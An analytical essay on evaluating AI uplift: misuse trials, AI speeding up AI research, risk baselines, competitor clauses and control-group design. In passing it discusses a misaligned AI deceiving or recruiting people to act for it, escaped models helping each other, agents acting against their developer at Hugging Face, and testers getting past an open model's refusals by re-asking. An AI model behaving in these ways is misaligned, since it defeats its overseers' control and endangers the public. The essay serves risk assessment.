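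Researchers can, however, randomise the safeguards. OpenAI's comparison of the same model under research and product conditions is structured much like an uplift study, with a baseline and a measured difference. But it shows how much a safeguard reduces the danger, not how much the model helps anyone.

The other defence treats the misaligned AI as the attacker. CSIS, which allows for this case, describes an attacker's skills and resources as a ladder to which AI adds the missing rungs. It concludes that OpenAI's agents climbed much of the cyber ladder by themselves. On this view, evaluators can keep their existing tests. A model that can't break into a hardened network for a criminal can't do it for itself either, so the same hacking tests help to estimate $p$ in both cases.

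That is a real advantage, and low capability remains one of the strongest reasons to think a model is safe. But the results carry over less well in biology, where a person with a laboratory can follow a model's advice but a model alone can't do the physical work. It would have to get people to do it by hiring, persuading or deceiving them. Evaluators would then need to measure how much human help raises the AI's chance of success, much as a full version of OpenAI's Astra test would measure how much an expert adds to an agent. The biology trials didn't measure this, and a model could be an excellent tutor for a novice yet unable to recruit anyone, or the reverse.

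When the AI itself is the threat, evaluators can compare an AI that has some kind of access with the same AI without that access, since a baseline without AI would be meaningless. METR found that agents on the message board reached milestones they could not have reached alone, so the board gave them a kind of uplift. Experiments could measure how much an agent gains from internet access, money or contact with other agents, and a developer could use the results to decide which to withhold.

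Treating the AI as an attacker also assumes that it will try to attack. CSIS points out that an aligned model can be dangerous, for example when it follows a criminal's instructions, and that a misaligned one need not be. Human uplift studies could assume a motive because some people do want to build weapons or rob companies, and the police have some idea how many. A new model has no comparable record, and its propensity to attack may change with the next round of training.

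## Can uplift measure how far AI speeds up AI research?

Researchers at AI companies use the latest models heavily, largely to build the next ones. As in the biology trials, people do the task with help from AI. But these researchers intend no harm, and some of their work makes AI safer, so a large uplift isn't bad in itself.

The danger is that AI could improve too fast for human oversight and governance to respond, a scenario Google describes in its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro. If progress doubled in speed, a law that takes two years to pass would come into force four years' worth of progress late at the current pace, instead of two.

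The evidence is also different. Evaluators testing a model for misuse have to worry that attackers will work harder than they did to get dangerous results out of it. But Google doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so it may use its own rate of progress as evidence.

### Productivity or progress?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each have one threshold for AI that speeds up AI research and another for AI that takes it over, although OpenAI's higher threshold also covers an extreme speed-up.

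| Developer | AI speeds up research | AI takes over research |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google | AI use makes progress substantially faster than historical rates | Fully automates the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost |
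| Anthropic | Progress at twice the rate otherwise expected, and twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much | Replaces all of its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five |

Of the three speed-up thresholds, only OpenAI's High level is about human uplift, since it concerns what the model does for each researcher. The other two concern the pace of AI progress. Anthropic also requires that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

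Anthropic also defines "double" as two years of normal progress in one year. Suppose that in a normal year compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Double the rate would then mean an 81-fold gain in a year (9 × 9). Anthropic notes that this is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity, because doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double its output.

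### From faster coding to faster progress

Suppose that coding is 40% of a researcher's work and AI makes it five times faster. The other 60% takes as long as before, so the whole job runs

$$\frac{1}{0.6 + 0.4/5} = \frac{1}{0.68} \approx 1.47$$

times faster. Even instant coding would only bring this to 1/0.6, or about 1.67. (This assumes that the mix of work stays the same. In practice researchers would probably choose projects that need more code, now that code is cheap, so the real gain could be somewhat larger.)

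Research also depends on computing power, which researchers need to test their ideas. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple economic model in which labour and compute for experiments matter equally. In this model, if labour becomes $L$ times as productive and compute for experiments grows as before, algorithms improve $\sqrt{L}$ times as fast.

Better algorithms are in turn only part of AI progress. In Anthropic's example they contribute half of it, and growth in training compute contributes the other half, so

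$$\text{pace of progress} = \frac{1 + \sqrt{L}}{2}$$

The 1.47-fold gain from faster coding then speeds up overall progress by only about 11%. Doubling researchers' productivity speeds it up by 21%, and doubling the pace of progress would take a ninefold increase in productivity. Cotra similarly estimates that it would take a 4- to 9-fold increase at first, and perhaps a 10-fold increase by now, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

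By this arithmetic, the companies' thresholds are far apart. On the generous assumption that a good assistant doubles each researcher's output, OpenAI's High level corresponds to progress about 20% faster than normal, while Anthropic's threshold requires progress 100% faster. But the equal weights are only an assumption. If experiments depend more on compute than on labour, doubling the pace of progress would require an even larger increase in productivity.

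### What programmers believe about their own speed

The best-known trial with skilled programmers is now mostly of historical interest. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers to do 246 real tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or banned AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

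The tools have improved a lot since then. Newer data from METR (2026) pointed towards some speed-up, but METR considered the data weak evidence of how large it was, partly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. The earlier finding that still matters is the gap of almost 40 percentage points between what the developers believed and what METR measured.

That gap is a reason to distrust self-reports from AI companies. According to a discussion that wunan quotes on the forum LessWrong, heavy users at Anthropic reported a median uplift of 2 times and a mean above 3 in one of the company's model reports. Cotra cites more recent, informal reports of about 12 times from Anthropic staff. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing,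 and because people rarely answer such questions accurately.

Even an accurate report can mislead. Suppose that in an eight-hour day a researcher with AI produces what would have taken her 40 hours by hand. She could honestly report a fivefold uplift. But if 32 of those hours went into extra charts and analyses that she would never have made by hand, and that are worth a quarter as much per hour as her main work, the value of her day has only doubled:

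$$8 + 32 \times 0.25 = 16 \text{ hours' worth}$$

### Agents at work inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how its researchers use agents. *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. In mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. That figure had reached $2,400 by November, when OpenAI published the sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Emberson describes a similar trend in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

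These figures measure inputs, so an agent that spends all night on a dead end adds to both the running time and the bill. OpenAI also reports more experiments per researcher, but its computing power grew considerably over the same period. The company expects overall progress to lag behind such figures because research has many bottlenecks.

The November report also covers research tasks that researchers gave to agents and that would take a person two to four hours. Agents completed an estimated 46% of these tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. The rate varied a lot by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model.

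A success rate of 46% isn't uplift yet, because it doesn't take into account the time people spend on instructions and checking. Take a three-hour task, and assume that the researcher has to do it by hand whenever the agent fails. If instructing the agent and checking its work take half an hour, the average time is

$$0.5 + 0.54 \times 3 = 2.12 \text{ hours}$$

which is 1.4 times as fast as working by hand. If they take an hour and a half, the average is 3.12 hours, and the agent has slowed the researcher down. The same success rate can therefore mean a useful speed-up or none at all. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, and probably avoid those they expect an agent to fail.

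Benchmarks suggest much greater ability than these workplace figures do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the length of task that models can complete 80% of the time. The lengths estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times the figure for real work at OpenAI and 41 times the figure for Google. The size of the gap is uncertain, because Naam extrapolated the benchmark figures from a general index of ability. But some gap is unsurprising, since benchmark tasks usually come with clear instructions and a way to check the answer, and research tasks often have neither.

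### Google's steady pace

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded in October that AI had automated some components of the company's research but had not significantly accelerated the whole process, in which people were still involved.

Automating part of AI research may not speed it up overall. A company can automate most of its typing and still spend most of its time deciding what to build, waiting for experiments and working out why they failed.

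The following month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to give a different account. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). An interview is weaker evidence than a formal assessment, but the situation may also have changed since October.

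The two statements don't have to conflict, because they may use different baselines. Uplift compares research with AI to research without it at the same moment, while acceleration compares today's pace with the past. Suppose each year's discoveries take 50% more work than the last year's, and AI supplies all of the extra work. Progress would continue at its old rate, but would slow sharply if researchers lost their AI, so AI would provide substantial uplift without any acceleration. This would not meet Google's threshold, and perhaps it shouldn't, since governments would have as much time to respond as before.

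### Has Anthropic doubled its pace?

The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. Using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

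Taken at face value, these figures imply a large labour uplift. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.72 times its old rate. In the simple model above, researchers would have to be about six times as productive to achieve this. Applying the model to the ends of METR's confidence interval gives a range of 3 to 15 times. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, says her estimate of about 10 "lines up surprisingly well" with the staff's reports of about 12. Because the range is so wide, this agreement only weakly supports either number.

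The faster pace may also have another explanation. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's models had a similar doubling in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have caused it. The likely cause was large-scale training of models to reason step by step. Anthropic's models showed no such jump then, so their jump in late 2025 could be the same one-off improvement arriving later. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. This drop is consistent with Anthropic catching up, although METR suggests other reasons, such as Anthropic's models being less tuned to benchmarks than others.

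METR accepts that factors other than AI probably influenced the start of the acceleration, but thinks that AI is the main reason for the current pace. Outsiders can't check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. There is fairly good evidence that Anthropic is improving its models faster, but any estimate of how much of the acceleration comes from AI depends mostly on METR's judgment, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

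It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic has reached its own threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company publicly said its acceleration was "not yet" a factor of 2. In the private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra reports that by November Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. She thinks it already has.

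A threshold of exactly 2 is hard to apply to an estimate that could be 1.5 or 2.8. Since the threshold is meant to give early warning, Anthropic would be sensible to treat it as crossed.

### When people do little of the research

In the simple model, doubling progress through AI alone requires researchers to be nine times as productive. That is possible only if the work people still do takes no more than a ninth (11%) of the time the whole job used to take. By then the uplift figure depends mostly on the size of this remainder. If AI does the rest instantly, researchers are 50 times as productive as the baseline when they do 2% of the original work, and 100 times when they do 1%. Going from 50 to 100 times would probably change the pace of research very little, since experiments would still have to wait for computing power.

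Human productivity is therefore most informative well before AI doubles the pace of progress. OpenAI's research still seemed to be at that earlier stage in September. People set the priorities, agents did very little high-level planning, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. A trial with OpenAI's researchers could still have shown how much AI was helping them. If METR is right about Anthropic, a similar trial there may already show more about the few things people still do than about the speed of research.

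The thresholds for AI that takes over research mostly leave out the human comparison and depend on whether AI can do the job and at what cost, much as evaluations of hacking agents now do. But METR criticised Anthropic's risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. Developers therefore need to measure the pace of progress directly, even while people still do some of the work.

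Measuring the pace of progress reveals a speedup only after it has been under way for some time. One way to reach OpenAI's Critical level is for progress to run at five times the 2024 rate for several months. If confirming this took three months, the company would by then have made 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate. Agents' success rates on long tasks and how often people have to step in could provide earlier warning, and OpenAI already tracks both.

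## What should AI be compared with when the baseline keeps moving?

OpenAI compares the pace of its research with its pace in 2024, and Anthropic compares its own with the fastest period before AI contributed much. Assessments of weapons and hacking risk also need a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the result more than tenfold. Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of completing an attack without AI, a 5% chance with a model that anyone can already download, and a 5.4% chance with a model that a company is about to release. The new model's uplift is 4.4 percentage points compared with no AI, but 0.4 points compared with the downloadable model.

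Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, named two baselines for measuring the risk a model adds. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI, for example by assuming the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Comparing a model with a pre-AI baseline shows how much danger AI has added in total, which a government needs to know when deciding how much to spend on biodefence. Comparing it with a post-AI baseline shows how much one more release adds, which a company needs to know when judging whether holding back its model would prevent any attacks. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety frameworks and found that developers were inconsistent about specifying which baseline they meant.

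### How small steps add up

The main danger of post-AI baselines is that every model can look acceptable while the total risk becomes unacceptable. If each of ten releases makes an attack 10% more likely than it was just before, then after the tenth release it is

$$1.1^{10} \approx 2.59$$

times as likely as at the start. A company that tolerates increases of up to 15% would approve all ten. A limit of twice the pre-AI risk would block the eighth release, which brings the total to 2.14 times.

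The same percentage increase also adds more risk with each release. The first release adds a tenth of the original risk, and the last adds nearly a quarter. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore recommends stating increases in absolute terms, and points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

In principle, anyone could recover the total by adding up the increments:

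$$p_{10} - p_0 = (p_1 - p_0) + (p_2 - p_1) + \dots + (p_{10} - p_9)$$

In practice the releases come from several companies that use different tests, and nobody is responsible for the sum.

The order of releases also affects who gets the blame. If two companies release equally dangerous models a week apart, a post-AI comparison assigns all the added risk to the earlier model and none to the later one. Once both are available, each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model alone would make no difference, even though withdrawing both would remove the whole increase in risk.

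*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raises two further complications. It is often unclear whether a company's baseline includes its own earlier models. If it does, the company can raise the baseline by itself. A company might also include models that it expects competitors to release in its baseline. Each developer could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

Alaga and Chen recommend that developers specify their baseline, publish more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. The last recommendation is by far the hardest to follow, because no single developer controls the aggregate risk.

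### Two baselines in one document

Google uses both baselines in its April 2026 framework. It defines its misuse thresholds relative to a world without generative AI, but when it assesses residual risk (the risk left after safeguards), it can take into account other companies' public models that are equally capable and less well protected.

The pre-AI comparison determines whether Google has to justify a release, and the post-AI comparison can make the justification easier. The two are consistent because a model can be very dangerous compared with the tools of 2021 and still add little today. But the pre-AI thresholds don't cap the total risk, because Google could accept weaker safeguards for the same model as more public models pass a threshold. The framework lists the post-AI comparison as one of several factors, alongside the scope of the release and how well the safeguards work, without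 specifying its weight.

Google may also judge its security (the protection of a model's weights against theft) adequate if it at least matches what other companies apply to similar models. Unlike the comparison of deployment safeguards, this rule also covers AI research and misalignment.

Anthropic deals with the two comparisons more openly in its July 2026 policy. Its reference point for novel weapons is the best AI models of 2023. In the risk reports it publishes every three to six months, it must analyse the absolute risk that remains from each threat after its safeguards. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models.

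If the industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on a marginal argument to go ahead, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve a risk report. If a marginal argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, must explicitly approve it too.

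These rules make it harder to use a marginal argument quietly, but they still permit one. Anthropic says its previous policy committed it to reducing its own models' absolute risk to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. It now considers this a collective action problem, because if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It says this situation has not yet arisen. The change is smaller than this account suggests, since the previous policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

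Developers don't agree on a pre-AI baseline either. OpenAI's "net new" criterion uses tools from about 2021, while Anthropic's baseline is 2023, which includes GPT-4. The difference may matter little for biological weapons, because the early trials found no clear benefit from GPT-4 and similar models. It would matter more for propaganda or phishing, because 2023 models already wrote fluent text, so a 2023 baseline would hide much of what AI has added.

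### When a competitor's model is the baseline

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined these clauses for GovAI in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks, and at least six referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

Their conditions differed a lot. Before lowering its safeguards, OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously that a competitor had released a dangerous model without comparable ones, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. Microsoft simply listed open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, among the tools it compares its own models with. Meta counted a model as critical only if a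 threat scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Taken literally, this means no model is critical once two companies have equally dangerous ones.

Anthropic had loosened its clause over time. In 2023 the clause allowed weaker restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. From October 2024, it allowed them if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent measures and this posed a serious risk to the world.

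The developers' case is strongest for misuse. If a criminal can download an equally capable model that never refuses, a refusal from a company's chatbot only delays him until he switches. Safeguards also cost money and block some legitimate users. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the same reasoning to open models, arguing that a model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates cheap and accessible capabilities. It concedes that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically.

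But the argument works fully only if everyone who would misuse the company's model could and would use the unguarded one instead. Suppose 100 people want help with an attack. Of these, 60 know about the unguarded model and can run it, while the other 40 would only try a famous chatbot. If the chatbot's developer drops its safeguards, the number of people who can get help rises from 60 to 100, or by two-thirds.

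Williams and colleagues identify three conditions that must hold for the total misuse risk to stay the same. Bad actors must know about the riskier model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain no extra benefit from using both models together. They consider the first two questionable, since an open model may, for example, need expensive hardware or more setup than a website. They consider the third unlikely to hold, since two models with different strengths can do more harm together than either alone.

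A company must also show that the other model is as dangerous and has weaker safeguards. This is difficult because even its own model is hard to assess. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. Open-weight models are much easier to check because anyone can test them. The developers' argument is also most convincing for these models, so a clause restricted to them would be easier to defend than one that covers any competitor.

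The argument mostly fails for accidents. If chatbots sometimes give dangerous medical advice, the harm depends on how many people use such a chatbot, and a second careless company exposes more people. Loss of control is similar. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might help each other.

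The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* rejects marginal reasoning altogether, using the example of a virus laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance of causing a pandemic each month, or 11% over a year. This is a good argument against careless companies but not against marginal reasoning. Other careless laboratories hardly reduce the danger from this one, so its marginal risk is still about 1% a month. Competitors' models lower a model's marginal risk only when they can substitute for it. A criminal can often switch to another model, but an accident caused by one model would rarely have happened without it.

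Williams and colleagues expect that standards could erode even if companies made every comparison correctly. One careless developer could prompt several others to lower their safeguards at once, or small increases in risk could accumulate unnoticed. They compare the developers' legal position to that of five asbestos mines that exposed the same worker, when exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but some courts would still hold every mine liable.

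European transport regulators also compare risks, but in a way that raises standards. Under a French principle that translates as "globally at least as good", a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. A competitor clause instead compares a developer with whichever rival is least careful. Anthropic's current policy also includes some upward comparisons. If all relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic commits to matching or exceeding their overall risk reduction, and to delaying its most capable models until it does.

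Conventional safety standards avoid much of the problem because organisations decide at the planning stage how much risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives the example of a rule that no single failure may cause loss of life, which stays the same even if a competitor has a poor record.

### How fast the post-AI baseline moves

For misuse, the best open-weight models largely define the post-AI baseline, because developers can't withdraw them and users can remove their safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and that testers got around this by asking again. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused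 none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in SaferAI's tests.

A new model should be compared with what attackers can actually obtain, rather than with the best model in existence. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reserves the most intensive testing for releases that exceed the closed models' capabilities. But an open model that only matches a closed one can still add a lot of risk if the closed model refuses dangerous requests and the open one doesn't, because many people then gain an ability they couldn't get before.

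Several groups estimate how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open model's score on a general index and finds when a public closed model first reached it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists similar estimates, including the cyber estimate in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Estimate | Abilities tested | Lag behind closed models |
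|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attacks | just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days |

The last figure is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag had since grown by 29 days because no better open model had come out. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

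The larger cyber lag could mean that open models are weaker at hacking than at other things, but the estimates use different tests, and the October figure predates the release of Kimi's weights. The choice of test affects the estimated lag considerably. A comment on *How far behind are open models* notes that METR's November 2025 evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2 put it level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released about nine months earlier. That evaluation measured how long a task a model can complete, and open models may lag further on long tasks than on short ones.

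A steady lag doesn't mean a steady baseline, because open models keep the same distance only by improving as fast as closed ones. AISI's February 2026 estimate was that the time horizon for cyber tasks doubles every 4.7 months. With a constant lag of 6.5 months, the best closed model could handle tasks about 2.6 times as long as the best open one could:

$$2^{6.5/4.7} \approx 2.6$$

Meanwhile, the open model's time horizon would grow almost sixfold each year. A post-AI estimate of a closed model's risk is then out of date about half a year after release, when an open model has caught up.

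Applied strictly, a post-AI baseline would let a company drop its safeguards at that point, but they would still have been useful. If unrestricted access causes 100 extra successful attacks a month, delaying it by six months prevents 600 of them. The benefit could last longer if defenders use the time to fix the flaws the model would have exploited, which is why AISI treats the gap as preparation time.

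That time is short, and everyone already has access to considerable abilities. In a controlled test that Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for around $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. A new closed model with the same ability would add little compared with the AI already available, even though it would have looked alarming in 2023.

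### Control groups that use AI

An experiment's baseline is its control group, and keeping AI out of that group is becoming difficult. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners in July and August 2025. Several of the problems the practitioners described come from running a slow experiment on a product that changes quickly.

Results from human trials go out of date quickly. A few months after RAND's chatbot trial, an agent solved the same challenges. One practitioner said that reviewers ask why a study didn't include some other model, but researchers can't rerun a human trial like a benchmark because they have to recruit a new group of people each time.

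The model can also change during the trial. A practitioner planning a cyber study noticed that the model refused far more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches all participants at once, the comparison between the groups can still be fair, but the result is an average across versions of the model. Paskov and colleagues suggest that companies guarantee researchers access to a fixed version.

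Users' skills change as well. Another practitioner expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about it. So a model's uplift can grow after its release even if the model stays the same. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how well people will use it over the next few years, but a trial only shows how well they use it now.

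Participants in a control group with internet access can easily use AI, either by breaking the rules or by accident. Accidental use happens because search engines now place AI-written answers above their results. Suppose AI raises the chance of success from 20% to 30%, and a third of the control group uses it anyway. The control group then succeeds 23.3% of the time, and the measured uplift falls from 10 percentage points to 6.7. Researchers would need more than twice as many participants to detect the smaller difference.

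Whether this is an error depends on the baseline the researchers wanted. If they wanted a pre-AI baseline, the result understates the uplift. If they wanted a post-AI baseline, a control group that uses ordinary AI tools may be more realistic than one that doesn't, provided that the researchers know which tools people used and how much. A control group that uses AI by accident suits neither comparison. The remedies that Paskov and colleagues collected include locked-down laptops, monitoring, and an amnesty after the study in which participants can admit to using AI without losing pay or facing any other penalty.

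METR (2026) reported in February that significantly more developers were declining to join its new productivity experiment because they didn't want to work without AI. It concluded that this probably made its estimate of the speed-up from AI too low. Suppose AI halves the working time of half of all developers and does nothing for the rest, so the average saving is 25%. If everyone who benefits refuses to take part, the trial will find no saving. Random assignment can't correct this, because developers refuse before they are assigned.

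METR had also cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, so it was hard to measure how long they spent on each task. If three agents work on three tasks during the same hour, each task takes an hour by the clock but only 20 minutes of the developer's time.

Professional hackers will probably be just as reluctant to work without AI in a trial. Biology novices have less reason to refuse, since most aren't used to doing laboratory work with AI.

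People who do agree to work without AI may no longer be a good pre-AI baseline. Suppose a programmer needed four hours for a task in 2023 and now needs two with AI. If she is out of practice and would now need five hours without it, a trial would show that AI makes her 2.5 times as fast, although she is only twice as fast as she was in 2023.

Murray and colleagues based much of their pre-AI baseline on records of real crimes, which have a similar weakness because each new year of data includes more AI-assisted attacks. Evaluators who want a pre-AI baseline should therefore keep older data and the detailed results of existing control groups, because they may be unable to collect either again.

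### Measuring both baselines at once

A trial could in principle measure both kinds of uplift by comparing a group with no AI, a group with the best model already available, and a group with the new model. If their true success rates were 10%, 25% and 27%, the new model's uplift would be 17 percentage points over the pre-AI baseline and 2 percentage points over the post-AI baseline.

Detecting small differences requires large samples. For an 80% chance of detecting the 17-point difference at the usual significance level, each group needs about 80 people, roughly as many as in each group of the largest biology trial and RAND's hacking trial. Detecting the 2-point difference would take about 7,500 people per group. The largest study that Paskov and colleagues discussed had nearly 5,000 participants in total.

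Human uplift studies can measure large effects against a pre-AI baseline, but they can hardly ever measure what one more release adds. This makes the problem of small steps worse. A company that ran a trial of normal size at each release would find no significant difference every time, even if ten releases added 2 points each and 20 in total. Evaluators can compare a new model with the previous one more precisely by running both on automated tasks, but those tests leave out the human user.

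### Do cyber baselines move faster than biological ones?

Baselines appear to move faster in cyber than in biology. An agent overtook RAND's human trial within months, while the obstacles in the biology laboratory seemed more durable. But the baseline includes which models people can get, what they achieve with them and how difficult the task is, and these don't all change at the same speed.

The available models seem to be improving at similar rates in cyber and biology. According to The Next Web, SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on tasks in both fields. Bogaart and colleagues report that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as often as specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A biology control group without AI is therefore becoming unrealistic, at least for tasks such as reading the literature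 and writing code.

What people achieve with AI models probably changes more slowly in biology, because someone still has to do the physical work and wait for cells to grow. But the evidence for this is thin, because the models in the biology trial are now out of date. Models are also getting better at guiding physical tasks from pictures. On Epoch AI's test of furniture assembly from photographs, scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. Assembling furniture is very different from growing a virus, but both involve looking at an unfinished task and working out what went wrong.

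Hacking targets also change, which makes cyber baselines less stable. An update may remove a flaw that an attacker could exploit last month, and defenders' own AI tools can make the next attack harder, so the baseline chance of success can fall as well as rise. Biology has no close equivalent, since the steps for growing human cells, for example, stay much the same from year to year.

Biological baselines may seem more stable than cyber baselines partly because researchers measure them less often. Researchers can rerun a hacking challenge on a new model in an hour for a few dollars, whereas the biology trial took a whole summer.

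## Should uplift be kept, narrowed or replaced?

Human uplift trials take months, and few are large enough to detect the extra uplift from one new model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless proposes making uplift a core measure of AI safety. Gupta and colleagues want to standardise the trials, and Anterola and colleagues want minimum thresholds for every developer. Anthropic has moved towards a written argument that its models are safe enough, with uplift as only part of the evidence.

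These proposals would have a developer measure quite different things before releasing a model:

| Proposal | Main measurements before release |
|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues | How well people do alone, the model does alone, and people do with the model, on safe stand-ins for dangerous tasks |
| Gupta and colleagues | Experts' scores for attack plans that non-experts write with and without the model |
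| Anterola and colleagues | Whether the model can complete a simulated network attack, how much it helps with the hardest stages of a biological attack, and how fast the company's models are improving |
| Anthropic | Whatever supports the argument, including the model's abilities, its propensities and how well the safeguards work |

A good way to test each proposal is to apply it to a novice using a chatbot, an attacker directing an agent, and an AI acting against its developer's wishes, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

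### Uplift as a core measure

Most safety tests leave out the person who would cause the harm. As Vaccaro and colleagues note, benchmarks score the model by itself, and people in other tests usually just grade its answers. Red-teamers, who try to get harmful output from a model, tend to stop once they have it, so they don't find out whether a user could have used it or could have found it with a search engine.

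Vaccaro and colleagues would give the same task to people with ordinary tools, to the model alone, and to people with the model. They then calculate an uplift ratio $U$ and a synergy ratio $S$:

$$U = \frac{\text{people with AI}}{\text{people alone}}, \qquad S = \frac{\text{people with AI}}{\text{the better of people alone and AI alone}}$$

Measuring uplift works well for a novice with a chatbot, although the result depends heavily on the task. The 2025 models had an uplift ratio of 5.4 (0.277 against 0.051) on the virology test that Zhang and colleagues gave novices, but only 0.79 on the core tasks of the laboratory trial.

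Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they need safe stand-in tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest scoring a stand-in's similarity to the real task on 18 features, such as the expertise required, and checking whether uplift on one predicts uplift on the other. In their worked example, a similarity of 0.78 gives an 88% chance that the stand-in is valid. But they chose the formula's parameters for illustration, and with those parameters even a stand-in with no similarity would have a 68% chance. They also count a stand-in as valid at a correlation of only 0.25, which explains about 6% of the variation. More fundamentally, properly checking a stand-in for a biological weapon requires results from the real task. Hacking trials mostly avoid this problem because they use real attack techniques.

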